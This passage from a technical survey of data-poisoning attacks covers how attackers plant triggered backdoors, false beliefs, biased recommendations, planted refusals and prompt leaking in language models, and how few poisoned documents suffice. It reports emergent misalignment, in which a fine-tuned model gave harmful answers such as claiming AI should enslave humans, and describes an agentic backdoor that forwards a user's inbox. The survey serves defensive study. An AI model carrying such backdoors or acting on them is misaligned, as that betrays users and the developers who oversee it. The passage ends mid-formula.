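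The attacker in these experiments could only add examples. They did not know the victim's training data or parameters, but they had separate data from the same source and, in most experiments, knew the model's architecture. Adding 126 poisoned images to 25,000 clean ones raised the error on one group of small photographs by 74 points. For the five worst-hit groups, the error outside the group rose by an average of only 1.3 points. In a face dataset with 7,000 training images, 29 poisoned images raised the error on one group by 50 points.

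ClusterMatch usually did more damage than FeatureMatch. In tests on census records, the model predicted a person's income, and the attacker added twice as many poisoned records as the targeted group had members. FeatureMatch raised the error on the worst-hit group by 25 points, and ClusterMatch raised it by 67. However, FeatureMatch can target groups that matter to people. On the same records, it reduced accuracy for Black women who had finished high school from 91.4% to 76.7%.

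Those results describe an attacker who can choose whichever group is weakest. An attacker who wants to harm one particular group may do less damage. On film reviews, the ten worst-hit groups lost an average of only 8 points when the attacker added one poisoned review for each real one. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) tested stronger attacks and found that groups in the census data still varied widely in how vulnerable they were.

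Jagielski and colleagues also proved a limit on defences. If the n training examples come from k separate groups and the learner decides what to do in each group from that group's examples alone, there is always an attack with at most n/k poisoned examples that is more likely than not to change the trained model. With 100,000 messages and 250 groups, for example, some group must have 400 messages or fewer, and the attacker can add an equal number of poisoned ones. Real learners do not separate groups so cleanly, and no group's accuracy fell to zero even when the poisoned examples outnumbered the group's own by two to one. The theorem also does not cover defences that use human help, such as a carefully checked test set that includes the group under attack.

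The three goals lie on a continuum. A targeted attacker with several inputs in mind is already partway to a subpopulation attack, because similar inputs are easier to attack together. Jagielski and colleagues aimed an existing targeted attack, Witches' Brew, at 30 images at a time, using 500 poisoned images. The attack succeeded on 7.2% of the images when they were drawn at random from one class and on 13.4% when they were drawn from one cluster.

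### Which inputs, and which wrong answers

Cinà and colleagues call an attack sample-specific if the attacker wants errors on particular inputs and sample-generic if errors on any input are enough. They also call an attack error-specific if the attacker wants a particular wrong answer and error-generic if any wrong answer is enough.

The weekly filter has only two labels, so the only wrong answer for a legitimate email is "spam" and the error axis makes no difference. Suppose instead that the provider sorts mail into an inbox, a promotions folder, an invoices folder and a spam folder:

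| | One particular wrong folder | Any wrong folder |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen emails | Send the competitor's bid to spam, where nobody will look | Keep the competitor's bid out of the inbox |
| Any email | Send everything to promotions | Misfile as much mail as possible |

The right-hand column is easier for the attacker because more outcomes count as success. Two studies may therefore report very different success rates for the same poisoned data if one counts any error and the other counts only the error the attacker chose. The attack on handwritten digits by Farhadkhani and colleagues, in which every 0 became a 1 and every 1 a 2, belongs in the bottom left because it covered all inputs but required a particular wrong answer for each.

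The word "targeted" causes confusion because authors use it for both axes. Here, a targeted attack is a sample-specific one. Fendley and colleagues, describing work on classifiers, use the term for the error axis, where "targeted" attacks aim at a specific label and "untargeted" attacks accept any error. Subpopulation attacks fit neither end of the sample axis. Cinà and colleagues discuss them under targeted poisoning, as a generalisation of it.

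### Poisoning to learn a secret

An attacker can also poison training data to find out what the rest of it contains. Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues published such an attack in *Truth Serum* (2022), about a month before Cinà and colleagues wrote in a survey that they knew of none. Tramèr and colleagues credit earlier work with a weaker version, in which poisoning revealed overall properties of the training data, such as how common a class was.

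Tramèr and colleagues define the attacker's goal as a game. The trainer secretly picks one item z from a list that the attacker knows, and trains a model on the clean data, the attacker's poison and z. The attacker then queries the model and guesses z. A is the probability that the guess is right. For membership inference, the list has two entries, a particular email and "nothing", so the attacker guesses whether the email was in the training set.

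The attacker needs poison that makes the model's behaviour depend as much as possible on whether the original email was in the training set. Submitting many correct copies of the email doesn't achieve this, because the model would then memorise it either way.

A filter that stores labelled emails and classifies a message by its five nearest neighbours shows how this works. The attacker wants to know whether a certain private email, which would carry the label "legitimate", is in the store. They add four copies of it, two labelled "legitimate" and two "spam", and a fifth, very slightly different version labelled "spam". Then they ask the filter to classify the email:

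- If the original is in the store, the five nearest neighbours are the original and the four copies. The vote is three to two for "legitimate".
- If it is not, the five nearest neighbours are the four copies and the altered version. The vote is three to two for "spam".

The filter's answer always reveals the secret, as long as no other stored email is as close as the altered version. The attacker needs the email's text and a way to query the filter, but never sees the store.

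Neural networks do not count votes, so Tramèr and colleagues used a rougher version of the same idea, adding several copies of the target that all had the same wrong label. The correctly labelled original becomes an outlier for a network trained on these copies, so its presence or absence makes a visible difference. The researchers tested 250 photographs from a standard dataset and set the attack to wrongly flag as present only one in 1,000 absent photographs. Without poison, the attack identified 7% of the photographs that had been in the training set. With eight mislabelled copies of each photograph, about 0.03% of the training data per target, it identified 59%.

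A photograph of a ship illustrates how poisoning can reveal whether an image was in the training set. Without poison, the network's confidence in the right answer was at least 99.98% whether or not the photograph had been in the training set. With 16 mislabelled copies, confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the photograph had been there and at most 2.4% if it had not, so any confidence above 2.4% showed that it had. Poisoning helped the attacker most with the photographs that were safest without it, raising the share identified from 0.1% to 43%.

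In one attack on a language model, the training text contained a secret six-digit number. With 64 poisoned sentences, the attacker needed a median of 230 guesses to find the number, down from 9,018 without poisoning.

In all these attacks, the model's wrong answers are a side effect. Attacking 250 photographs at once lowered the model's accuracy from 92% to 88%, but a real attacker would probably target only a few, so checking accuracy would do little to catch the attack. The attack harms whoever supplied the photograph or the secret, and that person may never use the model.

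### Goals for models that generate text

A classifier's possible errors form a short list. A language model writes free text, so the attacker can aim for almost any way of acting. The term for this here is a behavioural objective. Suppose that the mail provider adds an assistant, a language model that summarises messages and answers questions, and that its training data includes text from the open web. An attacker could want any of these behaviours:

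| Behaviour | In the mail assistant | A way to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Produces random characters when a message contains a trigger | Share of answers that another language model rates as extremely unlikely text |
| Refusal | Declines to summarise mail from one company | Share of harmless requests that it declines |
| Prompt leaking | Repeats the provider's private instructions | Share of the private text that appears in the answer |
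| False belief | States that an unlicensed pharmacy has a licence | How often it prefers the false statement to the true one |
| Biased recommendation | Favours one pharmacy over its rivals | Rise in favourable answers compared with a clean model |
| Loss of safety training | Writes a phishing email on request | Share of harmful requests that it fulfils |

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, compared four of these goals under the same conditions. Developers pre-train a language model on huge amounts of web text, then post-train it on smaller, more carefully chosen data to make it a helpful and harmless chatbot. Zhang and colleagues trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, replacing 0.1% of the text with poison in the form of invented chats between a user and an assistant. They then gave the models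 clean post-training and checked how much of the attack's effect remained.

After post-training, the poisoned models answered with gibberish up to 100% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger. Without the trigger, they were indistinguishable from clean models on the same measure. Gibberish was the only goal that Zhang and colleagues tested with less poison, and the attack still worked at a poisoning rate of 0.001%.

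**Prompt leaking.** The trigger made the model repeat the text that came before the trigger. Poisoned models with more than a billion parameters leaked more of their prompts than clean models did under a hand-written extraction attack, but the smallest poisoned model leaked slightly less.

**Loss of safety training.** Zhang and colleagues found no consistent sign that the trigger made the models comply with harmful requests more often. The trigger did change the answers drastically, often into incoherent text, but this was not the attacker's goal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had about 5% of the usual training data, may have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, had found that safety training did not remove backdoors, but the researchers had deliberately fine-tuned those backdoors into finished models.

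Zhang and colleagues tested attacks that plant false beliefs and biased recommendations without a trigger. The poison contained chats in which the assistant always preferred one product, or gave the wrong answer to a factual comparison such as which of two rivers is longer. The researchers used 50 pairs of each kind and tested the models on questions that were not in the poison. The poisoned models shifted towards the attacker's choice on both products and facts. The test compared the probabilities the models gave each answer, so it did not measure how often a user would see the wrong answer.

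Zhang and colleagues counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect after post-training. Three of the four attacks did, but the size of the effect differed greatly. An attacker who wants the model to output gibberish can expect it nearly every time, while one who wants to sell printers can only make the model somewhat more likely to recommend them. The second attack may still be worth more, because it affects every user who asks about printers and not only those whose prompts contain a trigger.

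Refusal wasn't among the four goals. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) made it a goal in its own right, poisoning fine-tuning data so that a model would refuse harmless requests with plausible excuses. Such refusals are hard to recognise as an attack because developers train models to refuse some requests.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) considers an attacker who wants to control an agent's actions rather than its text. It examines whether poisoned pre-training data can make an agent carry out a harmful action in its own environment even after all of its later training. For the mail assistant, the attacker's goal would be to have it forward someone's inbox to a stranger, rather than write a bad summary.

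### When the behaviour is broader than the poison

In all of the attacks described so far, the poison demonstrates the behaviour the attacker wants. For example, chats that favour one printer teach the model to prefer that printer. But training data can also produce harmful behaviour that it doesn't demonstrate. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and did not tell the user. The examples contained no political opinions, insults or threats. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as asserting that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers.

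The insecure code alone did not cause this, since fine-tuning on the same code did not produce the broad change when the user in the examples asked for it for a security class. One plausible explanation is that the model learned more than a habit of writing bad code, roughly that it is the kind of assistant that harms its users. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a trigger was present, and it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions only with the trigger.

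A developer could accidentally produce the effect that Betley and colleagues found, but it also gives an attacker a wider choice of data. Someone who wants the mail assistant to treat its users badly in general does not have to submit examples of bad treatment, which a content filter might catch. The attacker's goal also becomes harder to infer from the poisoned data. An investigator who finds insecure code in a training set might reasonably conclude that the attacker wanted insecure software, and test only for that.

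### Do availability, integrity and privacy still fit?

Most of these goals fit the three older categories, but some fit badly. Making a model produce gibberish looks like an availability violation, yet in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues the model works normally for anyone whose prompt lacks the trigger. They suggest that publishers could use the attack defensively, by putting the trigger on their own pages so that chatbots cannot reuse the text. Prompt leaking violates privacy, but it exposes the text in the model's context, while the attack by Tramèr and colleagues targets the training data.

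Attacks that plant false beliefs are the hardest to classify. If a user asks which pharmacy is reliable and the assistant recommends a fraudulent one, the question was innocent and nothing hostile got past the model. This is an integrity violation only if the term covers any output that no longer serves the person who relies on it. Under that definition, nearly every poisoning attack violates integrity, so the category is no longer useful for telling them apart. Emergent misalignment also does not fit one category, because a single change in training affects many kinds of answer at once.

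Fendley and colleagues argue that the older split between targeted and untargeted attacks doesn't cover models that write text. They sort what the attacker wants by how one would check for it. A **concrete task** is a fixed operation on the output, such as changing a classification to a particular label or inserting a particular word. A **meta-task** is a property that the output must have, such as containing an insult. A function φ gives each output a score between 0 and 1 for how well it satisfies the property. The attacker's objective can then be the average score:

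A(θ*) = average of φ(f_θ*(x)) over the inputs x that the attack is meant to affect

This formula covers refusals, insults and harmful answers. A wrong label is the simple case in which φ is 1 for that label and 0 otherwise. Researchers must also specify how they will recognise success, so the result depends on how good φ is. Zhang and colleagues used a safety classifier to decide whether their models had complied with harmful requests, and another might have classified some of the incoherent answers differently.

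Some goals do not show up in any single output. A sponge model gives the same answers as a clean model but uses more energy, so φ would have to measure the hardware's energy use. A single recommendation for one pharmacy is unremarkable, and the bias appears only when someone compares hundreds of answers with a clean model's. In the attack by Tramèr and colleagues, the attacker learns from the difference between a model trained on the secret and one trained without it, and neither model's answer has to be unusual.

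The scheme also leaves out who is harmed, so making the assistant write in rhyme and making it leak private instructions both count as meta-tasks. It therefore makes sense for a threat model to state the harm and the behaviour separately. If a fraudster plants web pages to promote a pharmacy, the harm is to users who trust the assistant's advice. The behaviour might be recommending that pharmacy, without a trigger, in at least 30% of answers about buying medicine, compared with 5% for a clean model. A tester can check this by asking a few hundred questions about buying medicine.

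## Which parts of the data the attacker can change

The changes an attacker can make depend on how they gain access to the training data. Researchers often group these changes together. For example, the NIST taxonomy (Vassilev et al., 2025) defines "training data control" as inserting or modifying training samples. Yet anyone can add an email to a provider's training set, while very few people can edit one already there.

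This section separates five powers: choosing labels, choosing features (the content of an example, such as the words of an email), inserting new examples, modifying existing ones and deleting them. Around the weekly spam filter, three kinds of people hold them in different combinations:

| | Features | Labels | Insert | Modify or delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who sends email | Any text they like | None, because staff or recipients choose the label | Yes | No |
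| A user who reports mail | None, unless they also sent the message | "Spam" or "not spam" for mail in their own account | Yes, by reporting | No |
| An intruder in the provider's database | All | All | Yes | Yes |

The spammer with 500 accounts acts as both sender and reporting user, and so chooses the text of an advertisement and its label.

### The changes as sets

Let D be the n examples the provider would have trained on without an attack, and suppose the attacker can make at most m changes. Each power then gives the attacker a set of training sets to choose from:

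- **Insertion:** D ∪ P, where P holds at most m examples.
- **Deletion:** D \ S, where S holds at most m examples from D.
- **Modification:** (D \ S) ∪ P, where S and P have the same size, at most m.
- **Label control:** D with at most m of the labels y_i changed and every x_i left alone.
- **Feature control:** D with at most m of the inputs x_i changed and every y_i left alone. Researchers often add the limit ‖x_i′ − x_i‖ ≤ ε, which keeps each altered input close to the original.

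Clean-label insertion is a narrower version of insertion in which the attacker picks each x in P, but its label must be c(x), the label an honest labeller would give it.

Authors group these sets in different ways. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) separates attackers who alter examples within fixed limits from attackers who can replace them with anything. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) adds removal as a third type because of machine unlearning, in which a developer must make a model forget particular training examples. Someone who can have their own data deleted on request can do this on a small scale without breaking into any system.

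The order of the data can matter too, since a neural network learns from its examples a few at a time. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) also lets the attacker choose where the poisoned examples go in the training sequence, while *Exact Certification* assumes that each poisoned example keeps the position of the one it replaced.

### Which powers are stronger

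An attacker who can modify an example can choose to change only its label or only its content, so modification includes label control and feature control as special cases. Modifying m examples is equivalent to deleting m and inserting m, so *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) does not treat insertion with deletion as a separate case.

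An attacker who can modify m examples is at least as powerful as one who can insert m, provided the final training sets are the same size. Suppose one attacker inserts 500 messages into a spam filter's training set of 99,500 clean ones, and another overwrites 500 messages in a clean set of 100,000. If the second attacker picks the messages at random, both sets end up with 99,500 ordinary messages and 500 poisoned ones. But the second attacker can also target particular messages. If the set contains 400 legitimate messages in Portuguese, they can replace all 400 with Portuguese messages labelled "spam", leaving no legitimate Portuguese messages. The first attacker can add the same mislabelled messages but cannot remove the legitimate ones.

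Statisticians make the same comparison between two standard models of corrupted data. In Huber's model, the adversary can only add points, while in the strong contamination model it can also remove them. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) treats strong contamination as the harder problem, partly because the adversary can remove points and partly because it sees the sample before acting.

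Neither insertion nor deletion is always the stronger attack. If a defence takes the median of nine models' predictions and seven of them fall below some limit, inserting four predictions cannot push the median above the limit, and neither can deleting four, but inserting five or deleting five might. *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proves that worst-case insertions and deletions always affect a median equally. With an average, however, one inserted value can shift the result as far as the attacker likes, while a deletion can only remove an existing value.

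In the median example, the defence withstands four insertions or deletions but only two swaps, because each swap is a deletion plus an insertion. This is easy to miss when comparing certified defences, which guarantee that a prediction will not change unless the attacker makes more than a stated number of changes. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) counts the examples that appear in only one of the two training sets, clean or poisoned, so a flipped label counts twice. A guarantee against ten changes by this measure covers ten inserted emails but only five flipped labels.

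### Labels without features

Label flipping changes the labels but not the examples. Cinà and colleagues credit the idea to *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011), which showed that an adversary who controls some training data can subvert a support vector machine, and proposed a correction to make it more robust.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, turned the choice of labels into an optimisation problem. For each example i, let z_i be 1 if the attacker flips its label and 0 otherwise, and let c_i be the cost or risk of flipping it. The attacker looks for the flips that

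maximise the error of the model trained on the flipped labels, subject to Σ c_i z_i ≤ C

where C is what the attacker can afford. In the spam filter, a label that users supply might cost the attacker one account, while one that staff supply might cost a bribe or a break-in.

Finding the best set of flips is very hard because the effect of each flip depends on the others. There are more than 7 × 10³⁰ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and Xiao and colleagues gave up on an exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core workstation. Their approximate method, ALFA, takes about three seconds. It accounts for how the flips will affect the victim's training by looking for flipped labels that the clean model fits badly but a model trained on them would fit well.

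In a small test, Xiao and colleagues flipped 20 of 100 training labels and trained a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries. Its error rose from 3.2% to 32.4% when ALFA chose the labels, but hardly changed when they were chosen at random. Random errors probably pull the boundary in different directions and largely cancel out, while the errors ALFA chooses pull it the same way. Flipping the labels of the points nearest the boundary, as a careless labeller might do with doubtful cases, did the least damage, because this kind of classifier tolerates some errors there.

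The gap was smaller on real data but still large. Xiao and colleagues measured how many labels each method had to flip before the model did no better than chance. On one of their ten datasets, with 200 training examples and curved boundaries, random flipping needed 31.5% of the labels and ALFA needed 12.0%. A much cruder method, flipping the examples furthest from the boundary, needed 18.8%. Someone who reports obviously legitimate mail as spam is doing roughly this. With straight boundaries, the cruder method beat ALFA on four of the ten datasets, so an attacker can do well without solving the optimisation problem.

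Biggio and colleagues' correction worked against random errors but failed badly against ALFA. A defence tested only on random errors may therefore look much stronger than it is.

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) found that existing attacks that use only the training data, such as label flipping, were weak and often useless against deep networks.

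A targeted attack is much easier for someone who controls labels, because they can submit copies of the chosen input with the wrong label and the model will learn the wrong answer. The spammer who marks 500 pharmacy advertisements "not spam" is doing nearly this. NIST notes that researchers mostly study targeted poisoning without label control for this reason.

### Features without labels

In a clean-label attack, every poisoned example has a label that looks correct. This restriction is realistic wherever someone other than the attacker labels the data. For instance, anyone can submit a file to a threat intelligence platform, but antivirus software or another outside process labels it malicious or benign.

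The dictionary emails that Nelson and colleagues used against SpamBayes were clean-label poison, though the term came later, because they were spam and were labeled as spam. Neural networks do not score each word separately as SpamBayes does, so an attacker needs another method against them.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, developed one called feature collision. A neural network turns an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer classifies the image from those numbers. Let h(x) be the features of image x. The attacker chooses a target x_t, such as a photograph of a fish that the network should call a dog, and a base image x_b, an ordinary photograph of a dog. The poison is then

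p = argmin_x ‖h(x) − h(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²

The left-hand term is small when the network's features for the poison match those of the fish. The right-hand term is small when the poison looks like the dog, and β sets how much weight the attacker gives to appearances. The attack then runs as follows:

1. Starting from the photograph of the dog, the attacker repeatedly nudges the pixels to bring the features closer to the fish's, then pulls the picture back towards the original.
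2. The result still looks like a dog to a person, so an honest labeller calls it a dog.
3. The victim trains on it. To get this example right, the last layer has to move its boundary so that the poison's features fall on the dog side.
4. The fish's features are almost the same as the poison's, so the fish ends up on the dog side as well. The attacker never touches the photograph of the fish.

Shafahi and colleagues first attacked a network whose earlier layers were fixed, so the victim trained only the last one. Companies often reuse a large pre-trained network this way when they have little data. The victim had 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish, and the attacker added one poisoned image. The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5%. The attacker did not know the training data but did know the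 network and its parameters, which were needed to compute h.

The attack succeeded every time partly because the last layer had 2,048 weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, which let it fit every example exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% success is not generally possible in this kind of training.

When the victim trained every layer, an attack using a single poisoned image failed. Training on the poison with its correct label adjusted the earlier layers until the poison's features resembled a dog's again, while the target's features stayed where they were. This repaired the flaw that the attack had exploited in how the network represented images.

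To stop the network from separating the poison from the target, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each base image:

x_b ← γx_t + (1 − γ)x_b

with γ at 0.3 or less, and used many different base images. With 50 poisoned images, they made the network mistake a chosen bird for a dog in about 60% of trials. When the targets were airplanes that the network already found hard to classify, 70% of the attacks succeeded. At an opacity of 30%, the blended image is often hard for a person to notice, but at 50% it is visible. The victim in these tests was a small network that had already learned from clean data and was training for ten more rounds, so they say little about a large model trained from scratch.

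The same kind of attack could make a spam filter block a competitor's bid. The poison would be an email that any reader would call spam but whose features inside the filter match those of the bid.

### A backdoor with correct labels

Gu and colleagues planted backdoors by adding a trigger to images and giving them false labels. The obvious way to avoid false labels is to add the trigger only to images that already belong to the class the attacker wants the network to predict. To make the network classify images with the trigger as birds, for example, the attacker would add the trigger to photographs of birds and leave them labelled "bird".

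In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) added a trigger to training images without changing their labels. They used a dataset of small photographs with ten classes of 5,000 training images each. Even when they put the trigger on a quarter of a class, the backdoor worked more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. The network could already recognise a bird, for example, from its shape and colour, so training did not push it to rely on the trigger.

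Their solution was to make the photographs harder to recognise before adding the trigger. They tried two methods. One blended each photograph with one from another class, using a generative model to make the mixture look plausible. The other made small changes to the pixels that raised the loss of a separately trained network:

x_adv = argmax ℓ(f(x′), y), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The photograph still looks like a bird to a person, but its pixels now contain misleading evidence, so the trigger becomes the easiest way for the network to classify it correctly. Turner and colleagues found that, during training, the network fitted the poisoned photographs well but misclassified them without the trigger.

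Changing the pixels worked better than blending. Turner and colleagues suggest that blended photographs are blurry and contain little evidence for any class, so the network learns to follow the trigger only when other evidence is missing. The altered photographs contain evidence for a wrong class, so the network has to learn to follow the trigger despite that evidence. The attack needs this ability to succeed, because the attacker will later put the trigger on a clear photograph of something else.

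With 75 altered photographs, or 0.15% of the training set, the backdoor worked more than half the time for half of the classes. A version with a fainter trigger, tested against a victim who randomly flips and crops the training images, needed at least 300 altered photographs. Wherever the fainter trigger worked more than 20% of the time, using a fully visible one at test time raised the success rate to almost 100%. Limits on the attacker during training therefore need not apply at test time.

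Turner and colleagues also reproduced the attack with false labels. That version was already very effective with about 75 images and required no altered photographs. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) likewise reports that clean-label backdoors generally need more poison and still succeed less often than backdoors with label control. NIST agrees that clean-label attacks usually need more poison but considers their threat model more realistic.

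Text is harder to alter imperceptibly than images because a changed word is visible, whereas a slight change to a pixel value is not. One approach, which *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* attributes to Wallace and colleagues, keeps the trigger words out of the poisoned sentences. The trained model still gives the attacker's answer when the trigger appears, but a defender who searches the training data for the trigger won't find the poisoned sentences.

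### Adding examples and altering them

Lu and colleagues argue that an outsider can normally only insert data. The attacker may send examples directly to whoever is collecting them or put them on a website and wait for a scraper. Changing data the victim already has requires breaking into the victim's database, which they consider a less realistic assumption.

They make an exception for the owners of "unlearnable" photographs, who alter their own pictures before publishing them. In work on such photographs, the victim often trains on D_p alone instead of D ∪ D_p, because the owner has altered every image:

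θ* = argmin_θ L(D_p, θ)

Lu and colleagues point out that an attacker who can only insert data never controls every example. If a mail provider has 99,500 clean messages, an attacker could insert a million more and the clean ones would still be there. A method that ruins a model when the attacker controls every example may therefore fail when they can only add some. Lu and colleagues also cite a criticism that using such methods to protect data gives its owner a false sense of security.

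A threat model that allows modification should therefore specify who could make the changes. For the weekly filter, this would have to be an insider or someone who has broken into the provider's database. An attacker with that much access could often change the filter's parameters directly, in which case protecting the training data alone would not help much. For a model trained on web pages, it could be the owner of any page that the developer has listed but not yet downloaded.

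### What counts as a label in text

In a spam filter's training data, someone assigns the labels separately from the messages. Language models learn from several kinds of data, only some of which have labels of this kind.

During pre-training, a model learns to predict each next token from those before it. For a text w_1, w_2, …, w_T, the loss is

−Σ log p_θ(w_{j+1} | w_1, …, w_j)

The label for each stretch of text is the token that follows. If a web page states that a certain pharmacy "has a licence", then "licence" is the label for everything before it, and whoever wrote the page chose both. Someone who can only insert a page therefore controls all the features and labels in it, with no honest labeller involved. Zhang and colleagues used this control when they invented chats for pre-training data, writing both the user's questions and the assistant's answers. The closest equivalent to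 a clean label would be text that a reader accepts as true and ordinary.

In instruction tuning, each example is a request with an answer, and the answer serves as the label. Training usually computes the loss only on the answer's tokens. Suppose the mail provider collects questions that users ask its assistant and pays staff to write the answers. The users then control features but not labels. If the provider instead downloads a public collection of questions and answers, its contributors control both. Wrong answers can also be hard to spot, since a request may have hundreds of acceptable answers. For example, Shu and colleagues planted refusals with plausible excuses, which are false labels that a reviewer might accept.

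In preference data, the label marks which of two answers a person preferred, and an attacker flips it by marking the other answer. A paid rater who only compares answers controls only the labels, because users write the requests and a model usually writes the answers. Such a rater could teach the model to favour rude answers, or answers that recommend one pharmacy. To plant a backdoor triggered by a secret word, the rater would also need that word to appear in the requests, which requires either a second role that lets them write requests or a word that users already type.

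## How much data the attacker must control

The spammer with 500 accounts controls 500 of the 100,000 messages in the weekly training set. Researchers call this amount the poisoning budget and report it either as the count m or as the share p = m/(n + m), where n is the number of clean examples. For example, 250 inserted examples make up 0.25% of a set of 100,000 but only 0.0025% of one of 10 million. Collecting more clean data therefore protects a developer if an attack's success depends on p, but not if it depends on m.

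Inserted examples also enlarge the training set, so an attacker who wants them to make up a fraction p of it must add m = pn/(1 − p) examples to the n clean ones. With 100,000 clean messages, reaching 1% takes about 1,010 poisoned messages, and reaching 10% takes about 11,110. Cinà and colleagues group attacks by whether they poison up to 10% of the training set, up to 30%, or more. In this example, their lowest class runs from one poisoned message to about 11,110, which is too broad to be useful for most of the attacks below.

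### Why broad attacks need a large share

If we ignore the penalty on complicated models and average the training loss over all examples, the victim minimises

(1 − p) × (average loss on clean examples) + p × (average loss on poisoned examples)

If 250 of 10 million training examples are poisoned, the poison makes up 1 in 40,000 examples. An availability attacker wants the model to give wrong answers on ordinary inputs, for which the clean examples teach the right answers. The poison has to outweigh those clean examples, so early work on these attacks reported the fraction of training data that was poisoned.

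The spam filter SpamBayes illustrates this competition between clean and poisoned data. When 101 poisoned emails were added to 10,000 clean ones, five of which were legitimate emails containing a rare word, the word's spam score rose from 0 to about 0.95. In a set ten times as large, with 50 such legitimate emails, the same 101 poisoned emails raise the score only to 0.67. The attacker needs 1,010 to reach 0.95 again.

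The attacker can instead invent a word that no honest sender uses and plant it in messages that the filter learns as legitimate. The word's raw spam score is then 0, because no clean email contains it. SpamBayes pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards neutral, so the attacker still needs several messages, but how many does not depend on the number of clean emails.

The effect of poison therefore depends mainly on its share of the examples that resemble the inputs the attacker cares about. If n_g of these are clean and m are poisoned, the attacker's local share is m/(n_g + m). In an availability attack, n_g is the size of the whole clean set. In the attack on Portuguese mail, n_g is 400, so 400 false reports give the attacker a local share of half. For a trigger that never occurs in clean data, n_g is zero. This is a simplification, because models also generalise from one kind of input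 to another.

Poisoning a large share of the whole training set does not guarantee broad damage either. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), backdoors on two standard image datasets worked on at least 96.7% of triggered images. Even with 20% of the training set poisoned, accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 points.

Studies of general damage still express the attacker's budget as a fraction of the training data. The experiments in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gave every token of training text the same probability of being poison and measured how much worse the model predicted clean text. The damage depended on model size and how far training had progressed.

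### Carlini and Terzis on narrow goals

Carlini and Terzis showed early on, in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), that an attack with a narrow goal can need little poisoned data. They studied contrastive learning, in which a model learns to match images collected from the web with their captions. In a dataset of 3 million pairs, poisoning 300 images (0.01%) was enough to plant a backdoor, and poisoning three was enough to make the model misclassify one chosen photograph.

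An experiment on a dataset of one size cannot show whether the number of poisoned examples (300) or their share of the dataset (0.01%) mattered. To separate the two, researchers have to hold the amount of poison fixed and change the amount of clean data.

### The 250-document result

Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of their pre-training text and trained models of every size on the same 100 billion tokens. Developers usually train larger models on more text, and a common rule, Chinchilla scaling, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Under that rule, a model with 13 billion parameters would train on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million poisoned tokens.

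Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed instead. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. With three random seeds for each combination, they trained 72 models.

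Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is higher for less probable text, and treated a rise of 50 as a noticeable breakdown.

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents raised perplexity by more than 200, while 100 documents were too few for the attack to work. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the outcome had depended on that share, the attack should have been about 20 times weaker on the largest model than on the smallest.

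"Near-constant" is a fair description, but the main experiment tested only three poisoned-document counts, so its final results would not have revealed a threshold that rose from 120 to 240 documents as models grew. The course of training is better evidence, because the backdoor appeared after models of different sizes had seen roughly the same number of poisoned documents. Charts published by Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, show that with 250 documents the smallest model learned the backdoor latest and most weakly. Any drift across these sizes therefore seems to favour the attacker.

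In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that switches the model's language from English to German. They resumed training a public model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. When they packed many poisoned examples into each batch (the group of examples behind one update of the parameters), the attack needed more of them. They suspect that the attack requires a certain number of separate updates on poisoned examples, regardless of how many such examples there are in total.

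The pattern also held in fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, success passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these runs:

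success rate = (2/N)^(0.9^m)

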